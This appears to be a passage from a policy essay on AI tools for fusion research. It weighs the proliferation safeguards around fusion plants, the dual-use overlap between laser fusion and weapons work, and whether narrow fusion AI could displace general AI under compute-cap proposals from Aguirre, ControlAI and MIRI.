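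Nielsen thinks the best objection is that society usually copes. People allow new technologies, notice the problems and respond, as they did with the treaty that protects the ozone layer. He expects this to work well in the short term but fears that AI could bring changes too sudden for institutions to handle. Experts can misjudge such changes badly. Admiral William Leahy, a presidential adviser who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

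A reader of the essay replied that people have often seen dangers early. Physicists thought of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, and biologists have already warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The reader concluded that an advanced AI could also foresee such dangers and avoid developing the technology. These examples are a good reason to involve experts who know where fusion research borders on weapons research, because someone has to look for such dangers to foresee them.

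Nielsen's argument assumes artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at almost every intellectual task and can act in the physical world. It applies much less to a model that improves plasma control by a few per cent. Quantum mechanics is also an extreme example, because so much of physics and chemistry depends on it. Knowing how to avoid a tearing instability in one kind of tokamak has far fewer uses, good or bad.

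His essay does contain a point in favour of narrow AI. He lists differential technological development among the efforts to make the world safer, and a reader summed it up as slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones. A funder who pays for a narrow tool chooses which science it speeds up, whereas users of a general system make that choice later, and some of them will choose badly.

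### What assessments of fusion machines conclude

Fusion plants raise concerns about proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries or groups. An operator might misuse a plant's neutrons or divert fuel that also has military uses.

In *Proliferation Risks of Magnetic Fusion Energy*, Glaser and Goldston (2012) considered three ways a government could use fusion to make material for nuclear weapons. It could build a secret plant, secretly misuse a plant that inspectors know about, or openly break its commitments and use a declared plant for weapons. In each case they found that the risk could be much lower than with fission, provided that designers make the plant suitable for safeguards, the measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

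A companion paper, *Safeguard Requirements for Fusion Power Plants* (2012), concluded that fusion is highly attractive from a non-proliferation standpoint only if safeguards are in place. It outlined a possible way to bring fusion plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The comparison with fission also depends on what a fusion plant replaces. It favours fusion if a country would otherwise build a fission reactor, but is much less relevant if the country would otherwise build solar panels.

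*Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022), by contrast, argues against extending the safeguards system built for fission to fusion plants. It describes the concerns as theoretical and finds no material practical risk of proliferation. It favors export controls, which restrict the sale or transfer of sensitive goods and knowledge to other countries. Desai, Hua and colleagues also argued, in an April 2025 brief for the Atlantic Council, that fusion should have its own regulatory path because its materials and processes differ so much from those of fission.

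The two sides disagree partly because they consider different situations. A plant that runs as intended uses no uranium or plutonium, so traditional inspectors have little to count. Glaser and Goldston ask what a determined government might do with the same plant. Their question matters more for designing safeguards, which exist to detect departures from normal use, but answering it does not show how often a government would choose this path to nuclear weapons over others.

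### Safeguards and export rules today

Existing rules only partly cover fusion. Englert (2025) points out in *Fusion and Nonproliferation* that the safeguards system centres on nuclear materials and does not fully fit fusion technology. *Nonproliferation and Fusion*, which uses the company Helion as an example, finds that fusion systems fall outside IAEA safeguards unless their design involves using, making or processing nuclear material. The agency may still request access in countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider rights.

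According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, safeguards would apply automatically if an operator used or produced nuclear material in a fusion machine. In practice, though, somebody first has to know that the material is there. Hammoud and Khan (2026), in *A new look at non-proliferation for fusion energy*, note that today's requirements depend on whether a site has declared such material.

According to the NRC, the Commerce Department controls exports of fusion machines from the United States and has already approved American equipment for ITER, while the NRC controls exports of tritium. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules, explicitly excludes fusion reactors from its list of items that require safeguards. In its proposed fusion rule of February 2026, the NRC left these arrangements unchanged but asked the public whether fusion machines need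 new export controls, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati (WSGR) reported.

Hammoud and Khan found a different gap in Britain, where no regulator is responsible for preventing the misuse of fusion technology. They also noticed that existing rules cover a plant's neutrons and its various fuels separately, and that no framework addresses the implications of having all of them on one site. They recommend that the energy department set up a group of fusion engineers, safeguards specialists and regulators to study this while designs can still change. They do not think it requires new treaties.

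In *Nuclear Fusion and its National Security Considerations*, a policy primer from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Lashanlo (2026) calls for IAEA safeguards at large fusion facilities and suggests developing them at ITER. Lashanlo also warns that excessive restrictions could stifle scientific collaboration and commercial growth.

New instruments may make inspection less intrusive. Dumé (2026), in *Antineutrino detectors could spot signs that a fusion reactor is producing weapons-grade plutonium*, reports on a technique that could monitor a plant around the clock from outside the site. The technique would help most with declared plants, since inspectors have to know where to put the detector.

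Faster fusion research leaves less time to close these gaps. In the earlier illustration of a twenty-year programme, AI saved 5.4 years, so regulators would have 5.4 fewer years to prepare. If safeguards take ten years to agree and build into designs, work on them would have to start about four and a half years into the programme instead of ten. This is a reason to start on safeguards early, but only a weak reason to slow down the AI, because the work needed is modest and much of it can begin now.

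Rules written for machines and materials are hard to apply to AI tools because a trained network, unlike a shipment of magnets, can be sent abroad in seconds without passing through customs. Lashanlo's primer treats knowledge and some fusion technologies as dual-use, and governments could apply the same reasoning to trained models. They would have to decide which models to control, since a rule that covered every plasma model would burden tokamak researchers while adding little security.

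### Laboratories with two roles

Laser fusion is the branch of fusion research closest to weapons work, and some of its leading laboratories do both. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore serves both energy research and the programme that maintains American nuclear weapons. Lashanlo quotes the US Department of Energy as saying that the facility's 2022 energy gain would support that weapons programme and provide insights into clean fusion energy.

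Private companies have also started to combine the two roles. *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (Heather Somerville, Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes a three-year-old start-up that is building a fusion facility in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The facility's developers say that by the end of the decade it will expose weapons parts to the kind of stress they would face in a nuclear explosion.

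Such tests can help a government avoid explosive tests, because it can check that old weapons still work without detonating any. Somerville reports that the same tests also help show that new weapon designs will have the desired effect.

Goldston and Glaser treat the knowledge from this research as a separate risk from any material a plant might make. *Inertial confinement fusion energy R&D and nuclear proliferation*, their 2011 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that classified weapons-related information had already spread through the international laser fusion effort. They worried that such knowledge could speed up regional arms races, and called for a direct and transparent review. Their 2012 paper on safeguards describes part of the danger as "vertical" proliferation, in which a country that already has nuclear weapons improves them.

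AI tools for laser fusion also have this double role. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, helped develop Prospero, the language model specialised for laser fusion. *When AI meets fusion* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the physicist Radha Bahukutumbi as saying that the project will give results "relevant to the Lab's national security mission". The laboratory wants Prospero eventually to design a new fusion experiment. Scientists would carry it out, then ask the model to improve on the result.

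Nothing in this account suggests that Prospero has produced anything dangerous, and Bahukutumbi describes it as an assistant to human experts. But a buyer or funder can't tell from the word "fusion" whether a tool has only civilian uses. A tokamak controller and an AI that designs laser-fusion targets are both fusion AI, but the second needs much closer review before anyone shares it. Advocates who want the energy benefit with the least weapons risk should prefer tools for magnetic confinement, where the overlap with weapons knowledge is smaller.

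### Withholding a dangerous result

Researchers who find something dangerous have to decide whether to publish it. On 5 December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

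Less than five months earlier, Anthropic had published other cryptographic findings openly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The company judged each finding by the harm that publication could do rather than applying one rule to all cryptography.

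Both companies had been looking for weaknesses, which is the main difference from Wentworth's garage inventor. They knew what a dangerous result would look like and had somewhere to report it. Before running a new design tool, a fusion laboratory could prepare in the same way by deciding which kinds of results its staff should show to a security expert first.

The secret in this case will also matter much less once everyone replaces the weak cryptography, and replacements already exist. The two companies plan to move their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027. There might be no similar fix for a weapons-related discovery. Researchers would then have to keep it secret indefinitely, while other teams with similar tools might find it independently, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their discovery. Even announcing that a secret exists can show rivals that the search is worthwhile.

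The companies acknowledged this limit in their statement, noting that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research and citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Withholding gives defenders more time, and how much that helps depends on what they can do with it.

Most tokamak researchers have little reason to copy this secrecy, which would worsen the field's shortage of usable data. Laser-fusion groups have more reason to review what they release. Government weapons laboratories already have procedures for keeping secrets, but start-ups and universities may have much less experience with them. The review that Goldston and Glaser called for in 2011 would now have to cover trained models as well as papers, since a model can reveal information from unpublished experiments used to train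 it.

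## Whether narrow fusion AI would replace general AI or add to it

A laboratory can build a narrow, well-guarded fusion tool without changing what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google builds next. If general systems carry most of the danger, as advocates of narrow AI believe, a fusion programme lowers the total risk only if it displaces some of the work on those systems. Otherwise, it slightly increases the total risk.

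### How much displacement the argument needs

The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose general AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a programme of narrow AI for fusion adds 0.1%. If the programme also shrinks the general risk by a fraction d, the total is roughly

10% × (1 − d) + 0.1%

This is below the original 10% only if d is more than 0.1/10, or 1%. The programme therefore breaks even when it lowers the general risk from 10% to 9.9%.

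The threshold is probably much lower for today's tokamak tools, because a magnetic controller is very unlikely to carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. If the programme adds only 0.001% to the risk of catastrophe, it has to cut the risk from general AI by one ten-thousandth. The threshold rises if general AI is safer than assumed. If the risk from general AI is 1%, a programme that adds 0.1% would have to cut that risk by a tenth.

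The sum leaves out the value of fusion power, which might justify a slightly higher risk. It also leaves out the work that rivals would take up. If they take up 90% of the work that one company drops, the programme has to displace 10% of general AI work to achieve a net cut of 1%. A net cut may not lower the risk in proportion, and the risk could rise if the most careful developers are the ones who leave. A delay helps only if people use the time to make general AI safer, as in the argument from waiting. And d can be negative, since a fusion programme might speed up general AI.

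### Whether money and researchers would move

Javorsky put this year's spending on superintelligence and its infrastructure at more than $540 billion. One per cent of that is $5.4 billion, which is more than Commonwealth Fusion Systems has raised in total. Fusion AI costs far less than a fusion machine. One of the larger items in Griffin's plan for British fusion data was a team of five data engineers. The low cost makes such tools a good buy for energy research, but funding them would barely reduce general AI budgets, even if every dollar came from there.

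Researchers are scarcer than money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute that Karnofsky criticised, has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. In the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. If the number is 10,000, fusion laboratories could conceivably recruit 1% of them, or a hundred people.

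If AI researchers left for fusion, their old employers would try to replace them, and most AI researchers who change jobs probably won't go into fusion. A reader of an essay comparing the two industries observed that people find it much easier to change companies than to change specialities.

### Fusion as a reason to build AGI

Narrow fusion AI could also weaken the case for AGI. If it helped produce a working fusion power station, Hassabis and others would find it harder to cite fusion as a reason to build general AI.

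The companies have stronger motives for building general AI, however. Aguirre says they would capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human labour. Governments fear that a rival will gain a military advantage, and a fusion plant would not remove that fear or the companies' financial motive.

The argument about energy matters more to voters and legislators than to AI companies, because voters and legislators have to decide whether a limit on general AI is worth its disadvantages. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, count slower benefits from AI among the disadvantages of a halt. Good narrow tools reduce that disadvantage. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, makes the same appeal by including "virtually limitless energy" in the hopeful future it describes without superintelligence.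 Fusion tools might therefore do more to make a law limiting general AI acceptable than to change any company's plans.

### Laws that limit general AI and spare narrow AI

A law could stop work on general systems even if companies didn't want to switch to narrow ones. The main proposals rely partly on limiting computation, because regulators can estimate how much a model will need before training starts, but can test its abilities only afterwards. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

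Aguirre would cap AI models at 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for operation, about the speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* apply these caps to every model, however narrow, but fusion tools fall far below them. The simulations behind van de Plassche's turbulence networks took 1.3 million processor-hours. If each processor performed 20 billion operations a second, the total was about 10²⁰ FLOP, ten million times below the training cap.

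Below the caps, the rules depend on autonomy, generality and capability. Aguirre rates AlphaFold as strong only in capability, so its developers would need no permission to train it but might have to make a safety case before releasing it. The same rules would probably apply to a turbulence surrogate. A plasma controller also acts on its own. If regulators rated it strong in both autonomy and capability, its developers would have to register it, make a safety case and pay for independent audits.

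Liability would push developers in the same direction. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, so developers would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of narrow systems could claim an exemption. A small model could also qualify on computation alone, but if a general frontier model produced its training data and no person significantly changed them, the computation used to train the frontier model would count towards the small model's total.

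ControlAI's plan aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, says that the US could safely build "tool" or "narrow" AI for work such as cancer research. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Data centres would need one if they could run faster than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which takes only about 100 H100 chips. Many supercomputers that run fusion simulations would therefore need a licence too. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would have to declare its purpose. This is meant to stop a company from training a dangerous general model and seeking approval for one narrow use.

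Some of ControlAI's prohibitions would also apply to small models. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* includes a rule that AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems. Read strictly, the rule would stop a general model from writing a small machine-learning program for a fusion laboratory, as one did for an Oak Ridge team working on material damage. It would also rule out Tegmark's plan to have a powerful AI build safe tools. In *Critique of The Narrow Path*, starship006 (2024) calls the safety conditions in *The Narrow Path* fairly burdensome and expects the measures behind them to be unpopular.

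MIRI's draft treaty, the strictest, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps both thresholds. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff. It also estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP training run costs only about a million dollars.

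The treaty permits research on specific applications, including materials science and scientific discovery, as long as it does not advance general abilities. An international technical body could also exempt work that the ban would otherwise prohibit. The examples given for these exemptions are safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, so fusion would have to qualify under "other activities deemed safe".

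| Proposal | Main limit on general AI | Small fusion model | Very large scientific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | No training above 10²⁷ FLOP | Lighter rules, depending on its autonomy and capability | Same cap as any other model |
| ControlAI | Licence above 10²⁵ FLOP and a ban on superintelligence | No training licence, but some prohibitions apply | Licence above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| MIRI | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | No approval below 10²² FLOP | Approval above 10²² FLOP, special exemption above 10²⁴ |

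Most present fusion models would fall below the lower threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, which 16 H100 chips would reach in about a week. To train a model above that threshold, a laboratory would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and would have to give the technical body's staff supervised access to all its training data. A tokamak group might tolerate these conditions, but a weapons laboratory training a model on laser-fusion data would almost certainly object. Under the treaty, a laboratory that exceeded the limits without authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

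The hardware rules would affect fusion research even where the training rules did not. Every supercomputer counts as a cluster under the treaty, and the treaty's parties must declare and monitor it. If inspectors could not verify what a machine's AI chips were doing, its owner would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues allow lighter inspection for sensitive sites, but fusion researchers would still depend on an inspection system that does not yet exist.

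None of these limits measures narrowness directly. If the 1.3 million documents used to train Prospero, the laser-fusion language model, averaged 10,000 word fragments each, training its 49 billion parameters on them once took about 4×10²¹ FLOP, using the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each fragment. MIRI's rules would have required no approval for that, even though Prospero has broad knowledge. MIRI accepts such cases because it aims to prevent more dangerous systems, and the treaty lets people keep using existing models.

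The limits would also have to fall as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP four years from now would match one trained with 81 times as much today. They therefore want to restrict research on training methods as well. Otherwise, regulators would have to keep lowering the limits, and ordinary scientific models would eventually need approval too.

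None of the three plans is law. ControlAI has since drafted a British bill that would ban superintelligence and restrict its "precursors" (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). The definition of "precursors" would matter a good deal to anyone training a large scientific model. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in September 2026 as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The government will not support it but may consider narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

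In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly by its ability to match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, which a plasma controller clearly lacks. But the bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had written rules, and their summary neither defines that phrase nor mentions an exemption for narrow AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that support for the bill was unclear when Sanders announced it.

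If such a law passed, the law itself would displace general AI. Governments could pass it without funding any fusion tools, so a fusion programme would deserve credit only for making the law easier to pass.

### The same companies and funders pay for both

Google DeepMind is a clear example of a company developing narrow and general AI at the same time. It is partnering with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on AI for fusion while continuing to develop its general Gemini models. Google has also invested in the fusion company.

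The partnership may even help Google's general AI business. It gives the company a good example of AI serving the public and gives scientists a reason to work there. This does not make the fusion research less useful or more dangerous, but the partnership seems unlikely to lead Google to train fewer general models.

Public money follows a similar pattern. The executive order that launched the US Genesis Mission in November 2025 directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models on one platform, and listed fusion as a priority field. The platform is meant to support both scientific models and AI agents that automate research. The following month, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Britain and the United States had also included AI and fusion in a single technology agreement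 in September 2025.

A funder who wanted narrow fusion AI to replace general AI would have to write that into the grant terms. For example, a grant could pay only for models trained on plasma data and require tests of whether they had stayed narrow. That would keep public fusion money from supporting general systems, although companies could still build them with their own money.

### Fusion power for data centres

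If fusion succeeds, it could also supply general AI with electricity. Microsoft expects a 50-megawatt Helion plant to come online by 2028, and Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from Commonwealth Fusion Systems' ARC plant. Altman invested $375 million in Helion in 2021. If fusion made electricity much cheaper, AI companies would be among the first to use it.

One objection is that the plants will come too late and be too small to matter soon. A large AI data centre can need a gigawatt, so Helion's first plant would supply about 5% of one, and the two contracts together would cover a quarter. ARC is not due until the early 2030s. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median dates for AI automating its own research range from 2028 to 2033, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If those dates are roughly right, companies will need other sources of power for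 the systems that automate AI research.

If fusion plants open too late to power AGI, that is a good answer to the worry about data centres, but it weakens the case that narrow fusion AI would replace general AI. The plants would also be too late to persuade anyone that AGI is unnecessary. Until one opens, advocates of narrow AI can only point to better research tools and promise fusion later, which general AI companies can promise too.

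Fusion power matters more if AGI takes decades, or if governments halt its development and later lift the restrictions. Fusion's effect on general AI depends largely on whether limits are in place before the power arrives. Cheap electricity would remove one of the constraints on AI growth, but if governments had capped the computation used in training, no one could legally use that electricity to train a larger model.

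### Whether AI companies have to race

Most accounts of the AI race treat it as a trap. Scher and colleagues call it a collective action problem, in which a company or country that stops alone falls behind. They estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On this view, fusion tools cannot replace much general AI without a binding agreement.

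Jeffrey Heninger, who worked in fusion before turning to AI policy, disagrees about the cause. In *Racing Towards Fusion and AI* (2025), he argues that the two industries have similar incentives. Each has around ten major players, could change the world economy, and needs about a billion dollars to build something impressive. Yet the fusion companies that grew out of universities and national laboratories mostly cooperate, while AI companies talk openly about beating each other.

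Heninger traces the difference to choices. In 1969, Soviet scientists who had got surprisingly good results from a tokamak in Moscow invited British scientists to measure its temperature. Fusion researchers kept working together through the Cold War. More recently, Commonwealth Fusion Systems has supplied rival companies with the superconducting tape needed for powerful magnets. Heninger concludes that companies race when their people collectively believe they are in a race.

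Readers of Heninger's essay thought the incentives differed more than he suggested. One argued that fusion mostly replaces other sources of energy, while AI could change almost every kind of work. An AI company that got ahead might also use its system to build better ones, until no competitor could catch up. Heninger answered that cheap energy had changed almost everything during the industrial revolution, and that nobody knows whether AI will improve itself this way. He added that leading companies could change the race by credibly committing to help the others catch up.

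Another reader pointed out that people have to design, license and build every fusion plant, so a company that opens its first one five years after a competitor can still do well. But software costs almost nothing to copy, so the first company to capture a market may keep it, as Google and Meta did, even if AI never improves itself. This is the more damaging objection because it relies only on how software markets already work.

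A third reader suggested that cooperation in fusion hasn't been tested yet. AI research was also fairly cooperative until GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, convinced many people that the technology worked, and nothing has yet done the same for fusion. Heninger replied that after SPARC reaches an energy gain above 5, he expects Commonwealth Fusion Systems to keep supplying tape, or planning to supply it, to at least three other fusion start-ups. If it stops, his account will look much weaker.

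His comparison has other limits. Much of his evidence comes from his own contacts in the field, and he concentrates on companies with academic roots, which one would expect to share their work as academics do. Helion, which he places on the boundary, is more comfortable talking about leading the race. He also concedes that AI companies expect larger rewards. Fusion and AI are also less similar in cost than when he wrote, as AI companies now spend more in a week than Commonwealth Fusion Systems has raised since it was founded.

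The history of fusion research still shows that a few well-funded organisations can pursue a valuable technology without treating each other as enemies, even across the Iron Curtain. It gives less reason to think that AI companies will start to behave this way. Heninger says that such a culture is hard to change once it exists, and that changing it means persuading many people and getting leaders to act differently. Building a better plasma model would not change the culture by itself.
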